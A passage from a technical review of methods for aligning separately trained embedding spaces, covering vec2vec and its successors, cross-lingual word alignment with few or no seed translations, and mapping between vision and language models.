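Newer embedding models, or encoders, give a single vector to a whole passage. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate one encoder's vectors into another's space without any paired examples. They were interested in security, because someone who stole a database of vectors could translate them into a familiar space and recover part of the original text.

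All the passages were in English, so this was easier than matching two languages, but it was harder in that the two encoders received entirely different passages, whereas most English and Spanish words have counterparts in the other language. Each encoder received one million passages from a collection of user questions and Wikipedia answers.

Their method, vec2vec, uses flexible neural networks instead of a matrix. One network, $F_1$, carries vectors from the first space through a shared intermediate space to the second, and $F_2$ carries them back. Training combines four losses, or penalties:

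- The adversarial loss makes translated vectors hard to distinguish from genuine ones, both in the final spaces and in the intermediate one.
- The reconstruction loss penalises any change to a vector that goes into the intermediate space and straight back to its own space.
- The cycle-consistency loss, $\|F_2(F_1(x))-x\|^2$ and its counterpart for the other direction, penalises any change after a round trip through the other space.
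- The vector space preservation loss penalises changes in the dot products between pairs of passages.

The cycle-consistency loss doesn't penalize a consistent swap. If $F_1$ exchanges "hot" and "cold" and $F_2$ exchanges them back, every vector returns to where it started. A loss for preserving dot products helps because it limits the networks roughly as orthogonality limits a matrix. On one pair of encoders, removing either of these losses, or the adversarial loss in the intermediate space, cut accuracy from 0.91 to 0.00. Leaving the training settings untuned had the same effect.

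Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec in all 20 directions between five encoders. Top-1 accuracy, the share of passages whose translated vector was closer to its true counterpart than to any other of 8,192 candidates, ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. Six of these results are weak evidence for vec2vec because they involve three encoders built on the same parent network, whose vectors matched at least 99 per cent of the time without translation. In the other 14 directions, untranslated vectors had an accuracy of 0.00, so vec2vec's scores of 0.82 and above there are due to the translation.

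Accuracy was much lower on hospital records, which are unlike anything in the training passages. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.60 across the same 14 directions and was below 0.30 in 11 of them. Yet the translated vectors were almost as close to their targets as before. In one direction, the average cosine with the true vector fell only from 0.87 to 0.85, while accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.08. The true record still ranked about 346th out of 8,192 on average, so the translation was roughly right. Hospital records are probably so similar to one another that a small error is enough to produce a wrong match. Borderline cases of harm could cause the same problem.

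### Best runs and average runs

The vec2vec accuracies come from the best of several runs. When Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators between related encoders for a fixed time, 14 reached an accuracy of 0.80. Only 3 of 15 did so between unrelated encoders. Choosing the best run by accuracy requires known pairs, which someone who needs this method doesn't have.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the adversarial training with a simpler procedure. It sorts the passages in each space into 20 clusters, then pairs the cluster centres across the two spaces so that the similarities among centres in one space match those in the other as closely as possible. This is the matching problem from the four-concept example, with 20 points instead of four. Any single attempt may go wrong, so the program repeats the process 30 times with fresh clusters and combines the results.

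The program then uses the paired centres as landmarks. It describes each passage by its similarity to each one, and pairs the passage with the average of the 50 passages in the other space whose descriptions are most similar to its own. It fits an orthogonal map to these rough pairs and improves the map by self-learning.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, reran both methods in ten directions between the same five encoders. They gave each side 250,000 passages and averaged over five runs, because no one could identify the best run without pairs. They measured FOSCTTM, the average fraction of candidates that rank closer than the true match. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

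| | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per side, original test | 1,000,000 | about 26,000 |
| Time for one run | 1 to 7 days on a graphics processor | under 10 minutes on an ordinary processor |
| Top-1 accuracy, original test | 0.82 to 1.00 (best run) | 0.96 to 1.00 (average of three runs) |
| FOSCTTM, 2026 rerun (average of five runs) | 0.4094 | 0.0003 |

On average, vec2vec performed close to chance. Even between encoders with the same parent network, its FOSCTTM was between 0.14 and 0.31, which was worse than leaving the vectors unchanged. The rerun used a quarter as many passages, but that is probably not the main reason for the poor results, because Jha and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.81 with only 50,000 passages on one side.

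Both methods received the same vectors in the rerun. Mini-vec2vec scored almost perfectly, so the shapes of the two spaces contained enough information to determine the match, and vec2vec failed because it didn't find it. A published success can therefore show that a match is possible without showing that the next attempt will succeed.

Schnaus and colleagues also tested what makes a method reliable, using their own refinement of Dar's procedure on one pair of encoders. Before any self-learning, the FOSCTTM averaged 0.103 with a single attempt at pairing clusters and varied widely between runs. Combining 30 attempts lowered it to 0.0003. The sorted similarity lists that had worked for words gave 0.499 at the same stage, which is chance level. This may be because two separate sets of passages lack the exact counterparts that two vocabularies contain.

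Even mini-vec2vec was unreliable in one direction, where the true match ranked about 21st on average and its rank varied widely between runs. In the other nine directions, the true match's average rank was below 2. Dar had already seen occasional failures on that pair of encoders, though about 90 per cent of passages were still matched correctly in those cases.

A handful of known word pairs would solve much of the problem of choosing between runs. Suppose one run produces a map that translates 80 per cent of words correctly, and another produces a map that translates fewer than 1 per cent correctly. If someone tests each map on five known pairs chosen at random, the good map will miss all five only about once in 3,000 times, while the bad one will almost always miss all five. Five pairs are far too few to fix a rotation in 300 dimensions, but they are enough to tell these two maps apart.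 They would not show that a map works for most texts but fails on hospital records, unless some of the five came from hospital records.

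## Where does alignment fail, and how far do known translations help?

A few known translation pairs can pick out a good run only if at least one run succeeds. Søgaard and colleagues found several near-total failures with the adversarial method, including the one between English and Finnish.

They tried eight language pairs, each time comparing the adversarial start with one from identically spelled words, which cost nothing to collect. The P@1 scores, in per cent, were:

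| Pair | No anchors | Identically spelled words as anchors | Difference in shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 | 3.98 |

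To measure the difference in shape, they took small samples of words and their translations, linked nearest neighbours within each language, and summarised each pattern of links as a list of numbers (the eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix). The score is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, so identical patterns score zero. It correlated closely with accuracy (about 0.89), but computing it requires some known translations.

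Greek, Finnish and Estonian do very badly in the first column, but about one run in ten did as well on them as on Turkish, and only the random seed differed between runs. The two spaces therefore held enough information for a partial match, but the search usually failed to find it. Estonian and Finnish each have more than ten cases and still matched each other without help, so a large number of case endings doesn't by itself prevent a match.

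The anchored scores may be slightly too high. *Comparable Corpora* (2025) notes that many entries in the standard test dictionaries are the same word in both languages, so some of the test words were probably among the anchors.

### Failures between English and Spanish

Even English and Spanish embedding spaces stop matching if the texts they are trained on differ enough. Søgaard and colleagues trained spaces on parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents, with 1.1 million sentences each. The adversarial method worked when both languages used the same kind of text, but scored close to zero when they didn't. Using identically spelled words as anchors gave decent results in many of the mismatched cases.

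Using different embedding algorithms for the two languages lowered accuracy just as much. Skip-gram learns to predict a word's neighbours from the word, and CBOW learns to predict the word from its neighbours. With skip-gram for both languages, P@1 was 81.9 per cent. With CBOW for Spanish, it was 0.0, although the CBOW vectors agreed with people's judgements of word similarity about as well as the skip-gram vectors did. Two good spaces for the same pair of languages can evidently have shapes too different for the method to match.

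Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning*, compared methods as well as texts. Their P@1 scores for English–Finnish were:

| Method | Wikipedia | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, no anchors | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Self-learning from similarity lists, no anchors | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| Self-learning from 100 known translations | 21.6 | 19.3 |

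The two methods that use no known translations each failed on the texts where the other succeeded. The similarity-list method avoided failures only on the Wikipedia texts, although a recent review, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), credits it with avoiding them consistently, even between English and Finnish. Alignment using 100 known translations worked on both sets of texts.

But 100 known translations weren't enough for every program. With the refinement procedure from the adversarial method, the same 100 gave 0.3 per cent on the Wikipedia texts, and reaching 19.5 per cent took 8,000. On Twitter messages, 8,000 translations left Finnish below 2 per cent and Spanish below 10, whichever program Doval and colleagues used. One map translated "timeline" as "instas", a word for Instagram. Known translations can help a program match two spaces, but they can't supply information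 that one of the spaces lacks.

### Eighty-seven failures in 210

Researchers who test only a few languages may happen to choose easy ones. In *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) ran 210 tests, covering every pairing of 15 languages in both directions. The languages ranged from Catalan and Norwegian to Basque, Georgian, Korean and Thai. The team used self-learning from similarity lists, which earlier comparisons had found to be the most reliable method without anchors. They measured its accuracy by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of scores given to each test word. A word scores 1 if its correct translation is ranked first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth.

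In 87 of the 210 tests, the MRR was 0.01 or less on all five runs. All 28 tests that started from Korean or Thai failed, and so did 10 of the 14 that started from Basque.

When the same kind of self-learning started from 500 or 1,000 known translations, it never failed, and it beat the version that started with none in all 210 tests. For Korean–Turkish, the MRR rose from 0.000 to 0.264 with 500 translations and 0.279 with 1,000. For Turkish–Thai, it rose from 0.000 to 0.109 and 0.137. The second 500 translations added only a little, and scores for these hard language pairs stayed low even with 1,000.

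Earlier papers had found that alignment methods given no known translations did as well as methods given 5,000. Vulić and colleagues attribute this to an unequal comparison, in which only the methods without translations used self-learning and careful normalisation of the vectors.

Anchors without self-learning did badly. With the same normalisation, a single fit to 1,000 known translations averaged an MRR of 0.101, while the method without anchors averaged 0.140 even with all its failures included. A few hundred anchors would fix the rotation if the two shapes agreed exactly, but each real anchor adds a small error to the map, and it takes many more anchors to average these errors out. A single fit to 5,000 reached 0.286. Self-learning gets a similar benefit from the extra pairs it finds.

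### Twenty-five words

The most encouraging result about small seed dictionaries is from Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2017), in *Learning bilingual word embeddings with (almost) no bilingual data*. They started self-learning from 25 known translations drawn at random from a list of 5,000 common ones, or from numerals that appear in both languages, such as "1992". The accuracies from English, in per cent, were:

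| Anchors | Italian | German | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 words | 39.7 | 40.9 | 28.7 |
| 25 words | 37.3 | 39.6 | 28.2 |
| Numerals | 39.4 | 40.3 | 26.5 |
| 25 words, best method without self-learning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The choice of words hardly mattered. Five different sets of 25 words averaged 38.2 per cent for Italian, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The numeral lists are less impressive than they sound, because each had between 2,148 and 2,772 entries.

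Artetxe and colleagues explain why so few words can do so much. Each round of self-learning raises, or at least never lowers, the sum

$$\sum_i \max_j\,(Wx_i)\cdot y_j ,$$

where $x_i$ are the English vectors, $y_j$ the vectors of the other language and $W$ the rotation. The sum contains no known translations. It only measures how close each English word lands to some word of the other language. The 25 anchors therefore choose where the climb begins, and the shapes of the two spaces decide where it ends. A random start fails because the climb gets stuck at a poor solution.

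The team tested this on only three languages, all European and written in the Latin alphabet, with between 0.9 and 2.8 billion words of text each. The method's success on Finnish, the only distant language of the three, is good evidence that a small seed dictionary can work where methods without anchors usually fail.

They also checked the English–Italian errors by hand. About a third were acceptable translations missing from the test dictionary. Many of the real errors were near misses, such as "BMW" for "Volvo" or one first name for another. Some were opposites, such as "destinatario" (recipient) for "sender". The same kinds of error appeared with 25 anchors and with 5,000. This is a worry for designers who want to fix the meaning of "harm", because a word and its opposite appear in similar contexts and so tend to lie close together. A map can put "harm" in the right region without separating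 it from "benefit", and anchors elsewhere in the space may not help.

### A minimum starting quality

In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) looked for the point where self-learning fails. They scored a starting dictionary by the average cosine between the words it gives and the correct ones, so a near miss gets partial credit. They then corrupted starting dictionaries by replacing translations at random, and ran self-learning from each.

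Self-learning succeeded only when the starting score was above a threshold. If a dictionary is slightly too poor, it produces a map too inaccurate to find better pairs, so the next dictionary is no better. The similarity lists gave a starting score above the threshold for English with Spanish, French, Italian and German, but below it for English with Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai.

This is why English–Japanese scored about 1 per cent in the detailed results (the paper's summary lists it as 0) when other pairs scored 80. The two languages could still be matched. With 74 known translations, the score rose to 49 per cent, and from Japanese to English the method reached 32.7 per cent with no known translations, using the same two spaces.

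Li and colleagues then passed the threshold without any translations. Part of the problem was that a single direction accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the Japanese vectors, against 6 per cent in the Spanish ones. The average cosine between two Japanese words was 0.99, so all the words looked alike and most of the matches went to a few hub words. Removing that direction lowered the average cosine to 0.03.

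They also first match the spaces in only 50 dimensions, which keep the broad distinctions and drop the fine detail on which languages differ most. They then use the resulting translations of 4,000 common words as the starting dictionary in 100 dimensions, and repeat this in 200 and 300. For English–Vietnamese, the match in 200 dimensions translated only 2.6 per cent of test words correctly. But its translations of common words gave the last stage a starting score of 0.58, well above the threshold of 0.15, and the final accuracy was 47.6 per cent.

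| Pair | Similarity lists, no anchors | Known translations (number needed) | Dimension reduction, no anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 0.1 | 37.1 (150) | 37.3 |
| English–Japanese | 1.0 | 49.0 (74) | 48.9 |
| English–Vietnamese | 0.7 | 47.1 (137) | 47.6 |
| English–Thai | 0.0 | 24.2 (147) | 21.6 |

The last two columns are almost the same. For these languages, a better search could recover from structure nearly everything that 74 to 150 anchors supplied. The anchors were useful for getting the search started. Removing the dominant direction was enough to repair the Chinese and Japanese pairs, Thai needed only the gradual increase in dimensions, and Vietnamese needed both.

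### Distant languages or too little text?

Languages that differ a lot from English often have small Wikipedias too, so alignment could fail because of the language difference or the shortage of text. To test whether the shortage was to blame, Søgaard and colleagues trained a Finnish space on 1.7 billion words from the web, about as much as they had for English. P@1 was still 0.0, and they concluded that the amount of text could not explain the failure.

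This test is weaker than it looks if the English space still came from Wikipedia, as it apparently did, because the larger corpus would then be a different kind of text from the English one. That kind of mismatch was enough on its own to make English–Spanish alignment fail. Doval and colleagues got 17.7 per cent from the same adversarial method with billions of words of web text on both sides, though that could have been a lucky run.

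In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) took Spanish, a language that is easy to align with English, and made it harder by cutting its Wikipedia down to the size of the Quechua one. They then mapped English to each language using a small dictionary of known translations. Spanish scored a mean reciprocal rank of 0.037 and Quechua 0.054. With the full Spanish Wikipedia and the same kind of dictionary, Spanish had scored 0.572.

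Researchers also aligned English with English, where the languages can't differ, but the match became perfect only once the smaller text had about a million sentences for common words and five million for rarer ones. Most small Wikipedias have less than that. Apart from the effect of text size, the Spanish, Arabic and Japanese spaces became easier to align with English the longer training went on. Researchers usually make the same number of passes through every language's text, so a language with little text also gets less training.

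These experiments show that a shortage of text is enough to make alignment fail. Whether Spanish and Quechua would align equally well if both had plenty of text remains open, because scores around 0.05 leave hardly any room for a difference to show.

With full Wikipedias, Spanish scored 0.757 and Basque 0.466, a gap of 0.291. Matching the amount of text and the topics reduced the gap to 0.243, and then stripping the grammatical endings from both languages reduced it to 0.129. That last step lowered both scores, but Spanish fell further, from 0.663 to 0.533, while Basque fell from 0.420 to 0.404. If stripping endings removes useful information from any language, Basque may have gained back most of what it lost, which would be indirect evidence that its endings were an obstacle.

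Languages can align unequally well even when their corpora are large. In the web experiment by Doval and colleagues, with 8,000 known translations for each language, Finnish scored 18.9 per cent and Italian 31.9 per cent, although the Finnish corpus was larger (2.8 billion words, compared with 1.3 billion for Italian).

*Language Unalignability* (2026) describes this literature as having systematically dismantled the assumption that languages have matching shapes, which seems too strong given how many failures disappeared after a change of text, algorithm or starting point. The causes seem to build on one another. With too little text or training, the vectors haven't settled, and no map can align them well. With enough of both, a difference in subject matter or algorithm can still give two good spaces different shapes. Differences between the languages also lower the best score that any single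 map can reach. Each cause produces a gradual loss, but together they can push the starting dictionary below the threshold, and then the score drops to zero.

Some mismatches should remain no matter how much text is available. Spanish "dedo" covers both fingers and toes, as Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard note, so no point in the English space corresponds to it exactly.

### Training the spaces to match

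If training conditions affect the shape of a space, researchers can also change the training. Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *IsoVec*, kept a finished English space fixed and trained the other language's space to minimise

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{text}}+\beta\,L_{\text{shape}} .$$

The first term is the usual skip-gram loss, which makes the vectors fit the text. The second penalises a difference in shape from the English space, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. One version of the penalty needs no translations. The similarities among the first 2,000 words of each language are sorted, and the penalty falls as the correlation between the two sorted lists rises.

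IsoVec helped a little under ordinary conditions. Without anchors, it raised P@1 from 13.2 to 14.2 per cent for Bengali, from 12.6 to 14.0 for Ukrainian and from 3.2 to 5.4 for Tamil. The gain was much larger when the English space was trained on web pages with a different program and the other languages were trained on news text. Ordinary training then scored 0.0 for all three languages, while IsoVec scored 13.5, 13.1 and 6.8. Known translations alone also avoided zero scores, with 10.5, 10.0 and 8.4, and adding a shape penalty raised these to 15.5, 17.3 and 10.9.

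The mismatch therefore came largely from training. But IsoVec makes one language's space more like the English one, which is more useful for translation than for testing whether two groups of speakers have the same concept, because forcing a match could hide a difference between them.

Marchisio and colleagues also found that measures of shape predicted small differences in accuracy poorly. Within a single language, their correlation with accuracy was often weak and sometimes had the wrong sign. A shape score can distinguish Spanish from Finnish, but it may not predict which of two Finnish spaces will translate better.

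### Recent work on low-resource languages

Most of these experiments are from 2017 to 2022 and use one fixed vector per word. *Edeflip* (Abioye and Ge, 2025) applied the same approach to Yoruba, which has over 50 million speakers but few digital texts. A Procrustes map fitted to 3,693 known translations correctly translated between 7 and 19 per cent of about 160 test words.

One set of Yoruba vectors came from Wikipedia, where many words lack the accent marks that distinguish letters and tones. The other came from carefully edited texts and covered five times as many words. The vectors from edited texts gave the best result, but only after Abioye and Ge centred them and scaled them to equal length. Without that step, the same vectors gave the worst result, and the nearest matches for "sea" included a word for old age. The researchers didn't use self-learning, which might have raised the scores.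 Still, poor vectors cancelled most of the advantage of having about 150 times as many anchors as the 25-word experiments.

Large language models handle many languages and often represent a sentence and its translation similarly. They are not a clean test of whether separately learned spaces match, because a single network learns all the languages, using the same parameters and many of the same tokens. The training text also contains stray translations, for example on bilingual web pages or in articles that gloss foreign terms. A few thousand of these would make a larger seed dictionary than most of those described here.

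*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this by using language models that were each trained on a single language. The separation was very good but not perfect. An audit found at most 0.1 per cent English in the other languages' training text, which in a gigabyte of text could still be a megabyte of English, or well over 100,000 words.

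One study gave translated sentences to pairs of models and compared the patterns of similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that is 1 for identical patterns and ignores rotations. Across 36 pairs of languages, the average was 0.78 for correctly paired sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Differences in corpus size can't explain this spread, because the models had equivalent amounts of text. Distance in syntax was the best single predictor of the scores, with a correlation of −0.64. The scores also rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The two causes from the older debate, distance between languages and amount of text, thus reappear in newer models.

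English also matched Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic well above the shuffled level. The gap between paired and shuffled sentences was 0.39 to 0.58, compared with 0.62 for English and French. Little text is usually available in these languages, but here each model had the full gigabyte.

Zhou and colleagues then fitted a rotation from the English model to the German one. They used it to insert the English model's internal state into the German model partway through a question about a capital city, and the German model's answer usually changed to the English model's. This shows that one model can use the structure it shares with another. But the team fitted the rotation on translated sentences, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have found the rotation without translations. CKA also averages over whole sentences, so two models with a high score can still disagree widely about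 particular words.

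## Can a few examples connect text to images and colours?

Matching English to Spanish links words to other words, while linking words to colours, directions or photographs comes closer to connecting them with the world. This is also harder, because a picture and a sentence have less in common than two languages do.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried an early version of this with four sizes of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, all trained only on text. The models could only take in text, so the researchers wrote out small worlds in characters. A direction was a grid of zeros containing a single 1, so a 1 in the top right corner stood for "northeast". A colour was its RGB code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Each prompt contained several labelled worlds and then an unlabelled one for the model to name. The examples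 did not change the model's parameters.

In the most important test, the examples left out some words. A prompt might show grids for "north" and "east" and then ask about south, or show the basic colours and some shades of red and then ask about navy blue. A model that had learned from text how these words relate could work out the missing ones.

The model could also answer from memory, since many web pages list colour codes beside colour names. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick built rotated worlds, in which every label moved in the same way. Someone wrongly told that east is north will infer that west is south, and a model that relies on relations between words should do the same. They also built random worlds, in which the labels followed no pattern, so these relations didn't help.

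GPT-3's accuracy on the missing words, in per cent, was:

| Words | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the listed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 spatial terms ("left", "top") | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| 8 compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| 367 colours | 23 | 21 | 11 | 0 |

The GPT-2 models scored at most 14 per cent in the true world, and on directions they did about as well as guessing. GPT-3, more than 100 times larger than any of them, did almost equally well in the true and rotated worlds. This is good evidence that GPT-3 used relations between words rather than memory.

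But it used them only partly. Two directions at right angles fix all the others, so a perfect learner would have scored 100. Anchors for "hot" and "wet" fixed "cold" and "dry" in the same way. GPT-3 also had trouble reading the grids. Even when 20 examples covered every word, it labelled new grids correctly only 43 to 45 per cent of the time. The colour scoring was generous, because Patel and Pavlick accepted "red" as an answer for "deep tuscan red". GPT-3 is now several generations old, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

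Coelho Mollo and Millière take the colour result to suggest that GPT-3's colour words may have nearly the same geometry as RGB space. They suggest that text could supply this geometry because words for similar colours, such as "red" and "orange", may appear together more often than "red" and "green".

### From photographs to words

The grids and colour codes were still text. Bender and Koller also described a model that learns from English text and a large collection of unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two. They doubted that it could answer when asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, reply that this depends on whether text vectors and image vectors have a similar structure. If they do, a simple map could connect them.

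They tested 14 vision models and 14 language models, all trained separately. For each concept, they computed two averages: a vision model's vectors for photographs of the concept, and a language model's vectors for the word in Wikipedia sentences. They then fitted an orthogonal map to about 5,000 of these pairs and tested it on other concepts, with 79,059 words and phrases as possible matches.

With the best pair of models, a correct word was among the 100 nearest for 64 per cent of concepts, compared with about 0.15 per cent for 100 words picked at random. Larger language models matched the vision models better, and a map fitted to only 297 pairs still did well above chance. The best vision model was trained on labelled categories, which may have given its vectors some of the structure of language. But a model trained only to fill in missing patches of pictures reached about 55 per cent.

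The nearest word was correct for only about 5 per cent of concepts. Li and colleagues say that a neighbourhood of 100 words corresponds roughly to a broad class of meanings, so the map usually found the right class but rarely the right word. The score is low partly because one picture can have several good names, such as "car" and "automobile".

The map also did worse on words with several meanings and on common words. With the same pair of models, the 100 nearest words included the correct one for 57 per cent of words with a single meaning and 25 per cent of words with four or more. The figure was also 25 per cent for the 10,000 most common words, compared with 64 per cent for rare ones. A word like "fair", which is common and can describe a verdict, a complexion or the weather, may therefore be hard to map correctly.

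Li and colleagues also tried several methods that use no pairs, and all of them failed. The methods often recovered the correct map when started from a noisy version of it, so the problem may have been the search rather than the structure.

### Matching photographs and captions without pairs

In October 2026, Schnaus and colleagues published a search that works without pairs, at least roughly. Their method, GeoWarP, refines the clustering approach of mini-vec2vec. It takes a set of photographs and a separate set of captions, each with vectors from its own model, and proceeds as follows:

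1. Draw 10,000 photographs and 10,000 captions at random, and sort each set into 30 clusters of similar items.
2. Pair the photograph clusters with the caption clusters so that the similarities within the two sets agree.
3. Repeat both steps 30 times with fresh samples, and combine the results into a matrix that scores any photograph against any caption.
4. Use the scores to pair photographs with captions one to one, and fit an orthogonal map to these provisional pairs.
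5. Use the map to pair a fresh sample, refit the map to the new pairs, and repeat this 100 times.

The second step does most of the work. Suppose photographs of kitchens lie close to photographs of meals and far from photographs of ski slopes. If three caption clusters have the same pattern of similarities, the program can pair them with the photograph clusters without any information about what they depict. Write $K_{ab}$ for the similarity between photograph clusters $a$ and $b$, and $K'$ for the similarities among caption clusters. After centring both, the program looks for the pairing $\pi$ that maximises

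$$\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}\,K'_{\pi(a)\pi(b)} .$$

Schnaus and colleagues match clusters first because images and text share mainly coarse structure, which makes individual photographs and captions a poor starting point. There are about $10^{32}$ ways to pair 30 clusters, and how well the program solved this matching problem affected the final result more than any other choice in the method.

GeoWarP had an average FOSCTTM of 0.154 across 21 combinations of a vision model and a language model, tested on everyday photographs and captions from the MS COCO collection. This means that, on average, about 154 of every 1,000 captions ranked ahead of the right one. Mini-vec2vec scored 0.223, and vec2vec, which had also done badly in the rerun on text encoders, was generally close to chance. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, scored 0.0006, or fewer than one caption in 1,000.

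A rough map can still sort small pictures into ten named categories with an average accuracy of 47 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It also worked, though somewhat less well (0.236), when the captions and photographs came from different collections. But in both cases, people had written the captions to describe pictures. Most text on the web does not describe anything visible, and Schnaus and colleagues expect it to match images less well.

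### What known pairs add

GeoWarP can also use known pairs to guide how it pairs clusters. In each new fit, the known pairs have the same total weight as the provisional pairs. For one combination of models, Schnaus and colleagues compared GeoWarP with seven other methods while varying the number of known pairs. Six of those methods needed between 100 and 500 known pairs to match GeoWarP's performance with none, and the seventh didn't match it with 1,000.

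With up to 20 pairs, the best rival's matching error (FOSCTTM) was at least 14 times GeoWarP's. The ratio fell to about three at 100 pairs, and at 1,000 an ordinary orthogonal map did nearly as well as GeoWarP. Structure therefore helps most when pairs are scarce. These results come from one of the easier combinations, where GeoWarP sorted 80 per cent of the small pictures correctly without any pairs, compared with an average of 47 per cent across combinations.

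To show what the pairs change, the team connected the map to an image generator trained only on photographs. When the map was made without pairs, the generator turned a caption into the right kind of scene but often left out details. Adding a few pairs made individual objects and features more accurate.

GeoWarP's average result also hides many failures. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs on each of 21 combinations, and 68 of the 105 runs failed, meaning their FOSCTTM was above 0.05.

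Their own method, ConsensusAlign, gets more information from the same photographs and captions. If seven vision models process the same photographs, we know which seven vectors belong to each photograph. The method joins those vectors end to end and compresses them into a shared image space, then does the same with the text models and captions to build a shared text space. It searches for a single map between the two shared spaces and uses Procrustes fits to connect each vision model to the image space and each text model to the text space. None of these steps uses a photograph paired with its caption.

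| | Average FOSCTTM | Failed runs (of 105) | Accuracy on ten picture-sorting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoWarP, each combination separately | 0.1457 | 68 | 10.9% |
| ConsensusAlign | 0.0099 | 0 | 19.6% |
| Orthogonal map fitted to 41,391 true pairs | 0.0036 | 0 | 24.7% |

Pooling helps because the shared spaces resemble each other more (CKA 0.73) than any single vision model resembles any single language model (0.48 to 0.68). Each model probably has its own quirks, which partly cancel out in the pool. For one hard combination, pooling without any known pairs did slightly better than GeoWarP with 1,000 pairs (0.0198 against 0.0227, where lower is better). On an easier combination, using pooling and known pairs together worked best.

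Pooling didn't help match medical scans or molecules to their descriptions. Both stayed at chance level (0.51 for scans and 0.52 for molecules), although maps fitted to true pairs reached 0.15 and 0.06. The wrong maps scored higher than the maps fitted to true pairs on the program's own measure of fit. The example of tropical and rainy languages had the same problem, and a more thorough search for the best fit would not solve it. Only outside information, such as known pairs, can show that a better-fitting map is wrong.

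Kordes and Dorent (2026), in *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, start with 100 to 500 pairs of photographs and captions, which serve as anchors. They describe each photograph by its similarity to every anchor photograph, and each caption by its similarity to every anchor caption. The two lists can be compared because the tenth entry in each refers to the same anchor pair. They then match all the other photographs and captions at once, giving every item an equal share of the matches so that no hub (an item similar to many others) takes too many. Finally, they train two small networks to reproduce the result.

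With 500 anchor pairs, the networks ranked the right caption first out of 400 for 37 per cent of photographs. They scored 22 per cent when trained on the anchors alone, so the unpaired material added 15 percentage points. For molecules, the scores were 22 per cent with the unpaired material and 16 per cent without it. A few hundred pairs can therefore produce a usable match in a field where Yin and colleagues got nothing without them.

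Kordes and Dorent report near-random results for methods without pairs, and conclude that separately trained models don't share enough structure to be matched without them. This conclusion seems too strong. They used smaller models than Schnaus and colleagues did, and ConsensusAlign successfully matched photographs and captions on which several older methods failed in almost all of Yin and colleagues' runs. Kordes and Dorent also counted only matches that ranked near the top. A FOSCTTM of 0.154 would put the right caption about 62nd out of 400 on average, which is far better than chance but would look much like failure on their test.

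### Do models of text and images converge?

The disagreement is part of a larger one about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. The name refers to Plato's theory that the objects people perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

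The original evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each pair, the researchers found the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model's space and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model's space, then counted how many pairs appeared in both sets. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this test detects only coarse agreement. In a collection of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles there, so both models pick them. With millions of items, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model may just as reasonably pick a caption about the same make of car.

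As this argument implies, the share of common neighbours among the nearest ten fell for images and text, from 13.5 per cent with 1,024 items to 0.8 per cent with 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared between 35 and 62 per cent after the same kind of enlargement. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the agreement between images and text stayed steady as the collection grew. The models therefore agree on broad categories but not on the closest matches.

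Captions leave out a lot, so the gap might come from missing information. To check this, the team generated captions of up to 500 words and compared how the models rank all the distances between items. Longer captions helped, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words. At that length, agreement between images and text was only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two good vision models. Within single categories it was 77 to 85 per cent, so the models do share some fine structure.

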